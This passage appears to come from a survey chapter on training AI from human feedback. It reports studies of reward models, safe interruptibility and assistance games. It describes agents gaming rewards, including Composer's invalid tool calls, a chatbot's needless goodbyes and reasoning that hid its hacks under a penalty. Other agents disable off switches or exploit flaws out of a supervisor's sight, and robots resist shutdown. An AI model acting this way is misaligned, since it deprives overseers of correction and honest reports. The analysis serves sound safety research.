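Live feedback was too expensive for Christiano and colleagues, but a company with enough users gets it without asking. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the user's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

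$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Tab should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

Like COACH, Cursor uses a *policy gradient*, a method that makes actions with high rewards more likely. The method works properly only with data from the current version of the model, since an older version would have made different suggestions. After each update, Cursor therefore releases the new version and collects users' reactions to it before updating the model again. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

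The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative and usage was otherwise unchanged, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and most of the benefit was fewer interruptions.

Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions. They prefer real users to simulated ones because people are much harder to simulate than the computers they use.

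### Hearts, edits and complaints

Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a message, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a larger weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 28%, or about 28 extra per 100,000 messages, but lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. A smaller weight raised the rate by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%.

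Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot kept saying goodbye to users who hadn't asked to leave.

A user's edit contains more information than a heart reaction. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on what users eventually wrote. The system records the code before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion. When the user moves elsewhere or changes the surrounding code, the system treats whatever is now between those two sections as the correct completion. A second language model shortens it to a suitable length, and the completion model learns to produce it through ordinary supervised learning. The acceptance rate for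 suggestions rose by ten percentage points in five months, but the team was also improving its data selection and cleaning, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from learning from users.

In conversation, the correction is often in the next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use an example in which a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Training goes back to the original answer and asks the same model how likely each *token* (a word or part of a word) would have been if it had already seen the complaint. The signal for token $y_i$ is

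$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that token. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.8 to 0.1. The signals are then about +0.41 and −2.08, so training reinforces the "yes" and discourages the model from continuing the sentence.

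*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines such corrections with a score. A judge model reads the user's next message and votes several times on whether the previous action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. A message like "Thanks, looks good" produces only this reward. If the message also explains what should have happened, such as checking a file first, the judge writes a short hint, and training moves the model towards the answer it would give with that hint.

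| Source | Human signal | Amount | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Over 400 million requests a day | 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Jackson and colleagues, Composer | Responses to the agent's work | Billions of tokens per cycle | Edits that stay in the code up 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups down 3.13% |
| Han and colleagues | Hearts | 1 million training examples, 10% with hearts | Hearts up 9.7% or 28% |
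| Dong and colleagues | Code that users settle on | 50,000 samples, from over 10,000 daily users | Acceptance up from 25.7% to 35.7% |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Follow-up messages | 14,000 logged conversations | AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, up from 37.9 to 46.1 for one 4-billion-parameter model |
| Wang and colleagues | Replies, repeated requests and corrections | Simulated users | Adapted to a user's preferences in about 10 sessions |

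Most of these gains are in the same kind of reaction that the system trained on, so they show that the training worked but are weaker evidence that users were better off. The AlpacaEval result is an exception, but the same small model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. It also trained on old conversations between users and other models rather than live ones.

### Ratings and unnoticed reactions

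A TAMER trainer knows that the machine is learning and can teach it deliberately, but someone who deletes a line of suggested code may not know that the deletion will train anything. This kind of feedback is useful to the system's developer because it is available for almost every interaction and doesn't come only from the few people who use feedback buttons. Dong and colleagues add that programmers' edits reflect a real stake in the result, since they have to make the code work, but admit that the final code may be a quick hack that the programmer meant to fix later.

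But people who don't know that their reactions are feedback can't correct a misunderstanding. If a Tab user dismisses a good suggestion because the phone rang, the suggestion may still receive a reward of −0.25. The grid-world trainers could notice that praise wasn't working and switch to punishment, but a user who doesn't know about the training has no reason to try, and influences what the system learns only through what their behaviour happens to reveal. Collecting such reactions also means recording private work, so Dong and colleagues call for strict anonymization.

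The developer has to interpret unnoticed reactions as well. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models do simulated shopping tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the user. In one version, a separate model read the user's reactions and classified some failures as successes when the user gave up politely, such as by thanking the assistant for trying and going off to look alone. Three of five runs collapsed after training on such failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a system trained on the true outcomes, but they then declined, apparently because clear verdicts were too scarce.

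Asking for explicit ratings would remove only some of this guesswork. A heart is easy to read as positive, but Meta's model for predicting hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Users also tend to give a chatbot lower ratings for refusing a request, even when it should refuse.

### The reaction as part of the objective

Tab's simplified reward is the clearest constitutive case so far. The same suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it. The judgment also depends on what the system does, since users accept some suggestions and reject others. Nothing else in this reward can override the user's decision, so a suggestion with a security hole counts as a success if the user accepts it.

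COACH is a less obvious case because MacGlashan and colleagues assume that the trainer has a target behaviour in mind, which would make each reaction evidence of that target. But the update uses only the reaction, so a key pressed by mistake changes the policy as much as one pressed on purpose. The reaction therefore has a constitutive role in training, whatever the trainer meant by it. The researchers used a different standard to evaluate their agents, which for Knox and Stone's Tetris agents was lines cleared. An agent that circles forever does poorly by the researchers' standard even though it does well on the objective it was trained on.

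The other systems put a model between the person and the score. A heart given today doesn't affect Meta's training until somebody retrains the reward model, and in OpenClaw-RL a complaint affects the score only through the judge model's interpretation of it. Kleine Buening and colleagues let the model being trained interpret the complaint, whereas Kongsilp used a separate, fixed model so that the one being trained could not change how it was judged.

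When users' reactions serve as the reward, a system is rewarded for anything that improves them, including flattery. It can also gain by preventing a bad reaction. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems and argue that real users make such problems easier to catch, because people who need working code will complain.

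Live user feedback works as a reward only if users can see when something has gone wrong. In Kongsilp's customer-service tests, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database that the agent was supposed to change. A model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

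## When the system learns to avoid the human's input

Composer *routed around* the human when it learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid requests. Routing around the human means learning to act in situations or ways that the human's input doesn't affect. A system can learn to do this without recognising that a person is involved, as long as avoiding the input scores better.

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. One is worth 1, but a supervisor watches it and stops the robot with probability $p$, in which case the robot earns nothing. The other is worth 0.8, and nobody watches it. If the robot counts interruptions as losses, the supervised route is worth $1-p$ on average, so the robot leaves it once

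$$1 - p < 0.8, \quad \text{that is, once} \quad p > 0.2$$

At $p = 0.3$, the supervised route is worth 0.7 and the robot gains 0.1 by leaving it. The supervisor may have had a good reason for every stop, such as children playing in the road, but the reward reflects only the lost deliveries.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives a similar example in which the robot does nothing wrong. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. An outdoor job is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot has a reason to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong wanted it to learn the job as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

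### Why the learning algorithm matters

Some standard algorithms already do this. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, both move the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, but they measure what comes next differently:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

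Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation $s'$, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there.

Suppose the supervised route has a checkpoint where the robot can continue for a reward of 1 or stop for a reward of 0, and the supervisor interrupts with probability $p = 0.3$ by making it stop. With no discounting, Sarsa values the route at $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$ and learns to avoid it. Q-learning values the route at 1, because continuing is still the best action at the checkpoint, so it keeps choosing the route even though it earns only 0.7 there on average.

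This works only if the training data record "stop" as the robot's own action. If they record that the robot continued and got no reward 30% of the time, Q-learning will also value continuing at 0.7, and the robot will leave. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, roughly, its own policy approaches the policy that would be best if no one interrupted it again, however often people have interrupted it before. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't, though a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often.

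The last assumption is awkward because, if the stop button always worked, the robot might never find out what lies beyond the checkpoint. Orseau and Armstrong solve this by letting the button fail at random, less and less often. In one schedule they prove sufficient, the button works with probability $1 - c/\sqrt{n}$ on the agent's $n$th visit to a situation, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, the button has a one in ten chance of failing on the 100th visit and a one in a hundred chance on the 10,000th. A smaller $c$ makes failures rarer, but the agent explores less.

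Safe interruptibility protects the person's corrective role, but the robot learns nothing from being stopped. That is fine if the reward is right, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. But if the supervisor keeps stopping the robot because its route is dangerous, a safely interruptible robot will still try to take that route the next day. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot treats a press of the switch as evidence that the action is bad.

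### Agents whose actions are modified

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to anything that changes an agent's actions. In its *modified-action Markov decision process*, a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ gives the probability that the agent actually performs action $a$ in situation $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. The function can represent a supervisor, a rule against certain actions or a damaged motor. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a neural network before letting it act.

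The experiments compared four algorithms, including two versions of Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa values the next step using an action drawn from the agent's policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. Evolution strategies ignore individual steps and search for whole policies that collect more reward. In one gridworld, the agent could disable an off switch that might stop it from reaching its goal. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements would be random.

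| Algorithm | Basis for valuing the next step | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Action drawn from the policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Action really performed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None, only total reward | Yes | No |

The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore interference with their actions, whether from a supervisor or from alcohol. A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the intended action when the whisky interferes and the performed action when the switch does. This is impossible if the interference also depends on what the policy would do in other situations.

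Orseau and Armstrong had seen a split between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn the best policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores interference. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the objective an algorithm satisfies once it has finished learning determines whether it ignores interference.

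Their third test has a flawed reward. The agent chooses between a simulated task, worth 0 points, and a real one, worth 2. It can exploit the flaw in either task for an extra point. If it enters the real task, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent gets the task it didn't choose.

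Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw in both the simulation and reality, so the supervisor kept catching them, which works out from the rewards to an average of −2.6. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploited the flaw there for an average reward of 0.6. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for a reward of 2.7. Choosing the real task and doing it properly would have earned 1.8.

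Langlois and Everitt say the lowest scorers are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. But a developer who picks algorithms by the reward they collect would choose evolution strategies. *Discovering Agents* (2022) similarly notes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores how its decisions may be overridden. Policy gradient methods like Cursor's usually credit a choice with the reward that actually follows it, so they would probably also learn to leave the supervised route in the delivery example.

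### Penalizing what a model writes

Penalties can create the same incentive as interruptions. Suppose an agent gains 0.3 reward by breaking a safety rule and loses 1 if a monitor notices. Breaking the rule then raises its expected reward whenever the monitor notices less than 30% of the time. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can then favour treating safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what the people who wrote them intended. More training can reduce safety if it makes the agent better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

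Google came across a related problem by accident. Developers can read a language model's written reasoning to check whether it is taking shortcuts, but in one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to that reasoning. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

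In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model's discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

The incident is only indirect evidence about human judges, because the run measured the effect of a training penalty, not how people give feedback. Someone who marks down every answer whose reasoning reveals a shortcut would presumably create the same pressure, since the training update depends on the score regardless of who gave it. But a person might also check the solution or reward the model for disclosing the shortcut, and the run doesn't show how much either would help.

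Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made the same mistake as Google in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least Anthropic's second such incident. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This might help researchers separate the effect of a penalty like this from other changes during training.

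### The Oversight Game

Another approach lets the agent ask for supervision and rewards it for asking at the right times. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) put two players in charge of a trained system whose policy stays fixed. At each step, the system proposes an action. The AI player either lets the action go ahead ("play") or asks, and the human player simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. If the AI player asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

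The human therefore cannot stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model situations where forced intervention is impossible or too expensive, and to isolate the agent's reasons for deferring.

Their main theorem says that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human cannot lose by it. The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, meaning that there is one shared quantity $\Phi$ which changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player changes policy. Each player's value then splits into two parts:

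$$V^{AI} = \Phi + U^{AI}, \qquad V^{H} = \Phi + U^{H}$$

$U^{AI}$ depends only on the human's policy, and $U^H$ depends only on the agent's. The second condition, which Overman and Bayati call the *ask-burden assumption*, is that $U^H$ never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing. In the proof, the switch leaves $U^{AI}$ unchanged, so if the agent gains, $\Phi$ must have risen. Since $U^H$ has not fallen, the human's value must also have risen.

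The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the players the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that raises the agent's reward also raises the human's. Overman and Bayati's shared reward subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The guarantee concerns this reward, so it protects the actual person only as far as the designer has penalized the right things. The person's judgment is corrective here, since changing it doesn't change what counts as unsafe.

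If the ask-burden assumption fails, the agent can gain while the human loses. For example, someone might learn how the system works by answering its questions. If playing raises $\Phi$ by 1 but the person loses understanding worth 3 to them, the agent gains 1 and the person loses 2 overall.

Weaker guarantees hold when the conditions are only approximately met. If the two players' values never differ by more than $\delta$, the human is sure to gain only when the agent gains more than $2\delta$. If each player's reward includes a private part of at most $\kappa$ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's value by up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 40 points, so the bound allows a small disagreement at each step to produce a large loss over a long horizon.

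Overman and Bayati tested the game in a gridworld where the system had learned efficient paths before the researchers put lava on them. The human player, also a learning program, could replace a dangerous move with a random safe one but had no information about where the goal was. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the players' rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. Violations also reached zero when the players had different private penalties, so the outcome was much better than the worst case.

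The players learned where to ask partly by letting the system walk into lava, which is acceptable only in a simulation. Overman and Bayati also used language models as both players in 144 office and household tasks. They report fewer safety violations there too, but leave tests with real people to future work.

### When not asking is right

One objection to treating all avoidance as failure is that asking takes up somebody's time, which the small costs in the Oversight Game represent. An agent that asked about every step would leave the person with much of the work, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Cursor's Tab is useful partly because it makes no suggestion when the user would probably reject it.

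In the lava world, asking and overseeing together carry a penalty of 0.2. If we ignore later steps, they are worthwhile whenever the risk of entering lava is above $0.2/50$, or 0.4%. If each carried a penalty of 10 instead, the agent should accept any risk up to 40%. So the designer's estimate of the value of the person's time determines how much danger the agent accepts without asking. In one of the language-model tasks, a user asks an assistant to place their first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say what to buy or how much, so a question is clearly worth the interruption.

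As the chance of an objection, $p$, rises, harmful avoidance increases and useful avoidance decreases. Suppose the supervisor stops only deliveries that would do harm, and deliveries on both routes are equally likely to do harm. An agent that asks in order to prevent harm should seek supervision more as $p$ rises. But the robot that counts interruptions as losses stays on the supervised route at $p = 0.01$, when the supervisor has almost nothing to stop, and leaves it at $p = 0.3$.

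A developer could check whether an agent asks more or less often in the kinds of situation where people have tended to say no. But once the agent stops asking in some situation, nobody records any more objections there, so the developer would have to keep reviewing a random sample of its actions, whether or not it asked about them.

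## When a learned model takes the human's place

A system can avoid its overseer's judgment by acting where that judgment has no effect. It can also *model away* the overseer by acting on a prediction of their judgment, so that the actual judgment no longer matters. Developers often design systems to do this because training needs far more judgments than people can give.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained small language models to write stories. A typical run had about 460 steps, each comparing two new stories for each of 192 prompts, or about 88,000 comparisons. A person who spent five minutes on each pair would need about 7,400 hours, nearly four years of full-time work. Nobody could judge the stories in advance either, because they don't exist until the model writes them. A second model therefore judged them.

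### Learning enough to stop asking

In an assistance game, the machine builds its own model of the person, and it defers less as that model becomes more certain. In the off-switch game, a robot with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$ gains 0.198 by letting the human decide. If it learns more, so that $\sigma$ falls to 0.2 while $\mu$ stays the same, the gain is

$$0.5 \times 0.9938 + 0.2 \times 0.0175 - 0.5 \approx 0.0004$$

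Reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.2 takes only 24 independent observations, if each is as noisy as the robot's initial estimate. The robot should then stop asking the human if asking reduces utility by even 0.001. The highest human error rate at which deferring is worthwhile also falls, from 22% at $\sigma = 1$ to about 0.08% at $\sigma = 0.2$.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Suppose a machine thinks people want one of three goals, each with probability one third. Pursuing the right goal is worth 10, pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, and people working without the machine would achieve 6. Acting on a guess is worth only 3.3 on average, so if the machine must either guess or shut down, it should let people shut it down. But it could also watch people until it knows which goal is right and then pursue it, which is worth 9 if the delay reduces the value by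 1. It should therefore resist shutdown while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn the answer later.

If one of the three goals is the right one, the machine is right to resist, because shutting it down would leave people 3 worse off. If people want something else entirely, the machine makes the same calculation and still resists. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would presumably use advice about the colour, but no objection to the paperclips could change its plan.

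Defenders of assistance games reply that the problem is with the machine's *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, and not with deference. If the prior gives some probability to what people actually want, and the machine reasons well, it stops deferring only when deferring would no longer help. Critics accept this but say that the whole difficulty is then choosing the prior. They wanted deference as protection in case the prior was wrong. If developers had a prior that could reliably learn what people want, they could apply it to data about people first and inspect the result before giving it to a powerful agent.

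The reply therefore works only if someone can write a good enough prior, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how little has to go wrong. In his game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. Both possibilities are equally likely. One time in ten, the robot has a sign error in its reward function, so it scores the −50 as +54. It then prefers the risky action whatever the human says, since it expects at least 2 from it. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, and even if every other game brought the maximum of 2, the average would be

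$$0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6$$

A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because a robot with the error has no incentive to follow it. Forcing the robot to obey raises the best achievable average to 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal without passing through the situation where the instruction works, it takes that path, and the average is negative again. Carey also tried compensating the robot for being shut down. This worked when avoiding the shutdown button carried a small penalty and failed when it brought a small gain.

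Carey concludes that an assistance-game robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such an agent shuts down appropriately if several conditions hold, including that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed. These conditions are demanding for a safeguard that people need most when something has already gone wrong.

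### Scores that rise while quality falls

When developers train a reward model on human judgments and use it in the person's place, the system receives no input from the person during training, regardless of how confident it is. The result therefore depends on whether the reward model still agrees with the person about the outputs that training favours.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible answers to a prompt:

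| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly prefers A to B and is wrong only about C, which is rare. Suppose the system uses *best-of-n sampling*, in which it generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Average acceptability is 0.74 with one answer and rises to 0.84 with four, because A usually beats B. With 100 answers, it falls to 0.47, because C appears at least once 87% of the time and always gets the highest score. The kept answer's average score rises throughout, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64.

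This is *reward model overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized language models against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$, which describes how far the system's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gold score followed

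$$\text{best-of-}n:\ \alpha\sqrt{K} - \beta K \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } \sqrt{K}\,(\alpha - \beta \log \sqrt{K})$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors reverse it. The values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks when $\sqrt{K} = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

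An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the errors that matter are those that training can exploit. The paper describes a prompt change that raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Measurements from 2026

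Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They proved, for a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large model instead of people, the dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted well. A fit using $\log M$ was nearly as good, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. If the formula held exactly, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the possible gain by only about 40%. Doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. More labels therefore allow more optimization, but developers can't expect to buy much of it this way.

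A more accurate judge isn't always better to train against. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before answering with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight settings the immediate judges trained better story writers, according to the same gold judge. In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the immediate judge's best-rated writer opened with the same line. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of new story pairs. When a different model compared 80 pairs of outputs, it chose the one from the writer trained with an immediate judge 42 times, so it remains unclear whether people would have agreed with the gold judge.

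Real human ratings are much less common in this research. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms published from 2012 to 2024 on people other than themselves. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings, in datasets where several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. They predicted the gain in human-rated quality as

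$$A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

Here $A$ measures how well the proxy agrees with people overall, and $B$ corrects for the actual quality of items with high proxy scores. The equation has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with $B$ in place of $-\beta$. $A$ and $B$ together predicted human ratings of new items better than $A$ alone, so two proxies that agree equally well with people on average can still produce different gains.

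Choi and colleagues checked their predictions only up to $K = 0.1$, and even choosing the better of two answers gives $K = \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19$. Their results are good evidence about very weak optimization, but the evidence for the decline under strong optimization still comes mainly from experiments in which a model stood in for the human.

### What the labellers marked

A reward model could also predict every label correctly and still have learned the wrong thing. *Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses using labelled examples to teach a system to build bridges. If the system learns to recognize bridges from camera images, it can satisfy its objective by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. Demski therefore considers a system that first learns a model of the physical world and then learns which situations in that world count as building a bridge. This system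 should reject the video, because playing it does not build a physical bridge.

Labelling is itself an event in the physical world, so a system trained on labelled examples of building a bridge can instead learn the concept "situations that people labelled as building a bridge". Suppose the labellers make ten mistakes in 1,000 examples. The intended concept fits 990 of the labels, while the concept about labelling fits all 1,000. Even if the labellers make no mistakes, both concepts fit every label. Developers can't fix this with negative examples, because they would need a case that the labellers had marked both as building a bridge and as not building one.

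More labels can correct a reward model that misjudges unusual answers, but if the labels reflect the wrong concept, more of them only add to the evidence for it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related gap between labels and what people want, which their experiments could not measure. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The labels accurately recorded people's choices, but people based those choices on what they could see.

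As a remedy, Demski proposes having people judge made-up cases, including worlds that contain bridges but no labellers. A person would say such a world contains a bridge, while the wrong concept implies that it doesn't. For this to work, the system has to describe cases from its own model of the world in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a hard problem in itself.

### AI judges

Developers can also replace the people who provide the labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), people write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model produces two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge chooses the one that better follows the principles. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, treats less dependence on human judgments as a requirement for sustained autonomy.

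*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. If human raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of 11 raters will be right 92% of the time. Asking an AI judge 11 times will not improve its 85% accuracy if it makes the same mistakes every time, and training can exploit those mistakes. Human raters also share some biases, such as a liking for flattery, so the contrast is not absolute.

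People still write the principles, and the AI judge learned to interpret them from text mostly written by people. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), many systems also keep some human supervision to maintain quality, and recent work combines many AI labels with a few human ones. The principles help define success, since rewriting one can change the score of the same answer. But they stay the same, whatever the system does, until someone revises them, so they are closer to an objective written in advance than to continuing human judgment.

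*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that if AI alone consistently outperforms teams of humans and AI, there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions. In one of its experiments, AI assistance stopped helping human raters as they got better at the task. The warning applies where human judgment is evidence about something else, such as whether a claim is true. If the person's judgment defines success, a model can't be more accurate than that person, although it can be cheaper and faster.

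### Bringing the person back

Collecting *fresh labels* means asking the person at intervals to judge what the system now produces. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add $\beta\sqrt{K}\log k$ to the final score. Going from one round to two would add $0.69\,\beta\sqrt{K}$, but from three to four only $0.29\,\beta\sqrt{K}$.

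In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) later ran four rounds with simulated labels. In the first round, the true score eventually fell below zero, but by the fourth it stayed positive even after strong optimization. Most of the methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization always remained. The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from every round and restarting the language model from its original version each time. Language models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from what they had learned by exploiting the old reward model, so collecting fresh labels regularly works better than using them to repair a model afterward.

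Another approach is to *ask when uncertain*. A developer can train several reward models and send an answer to a person when they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends such groups of models for estimating uncertainty. A single neural network that outputs one prediction isn't enough because, as Benavoli and colleagues note, it doesn't represent its uncertainty. This approach uses people's time efficiently, but the machine's uncertainty estimate determines when they are consulted, and that estimate can miss errors. Reward models trained on the same labels may all make the same mistake, so they won't disagree, and Carey's robot with the sign error has no uncertainty about the sign.

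A designer could instead give the machine a prior that never becomes certain. Yudkowsky objects that uncertainty helps only if the machine thinks people know something it can't find out for itself. If it can learn the answer by watching them, it eventually will. If no observation could settle the question, it can average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

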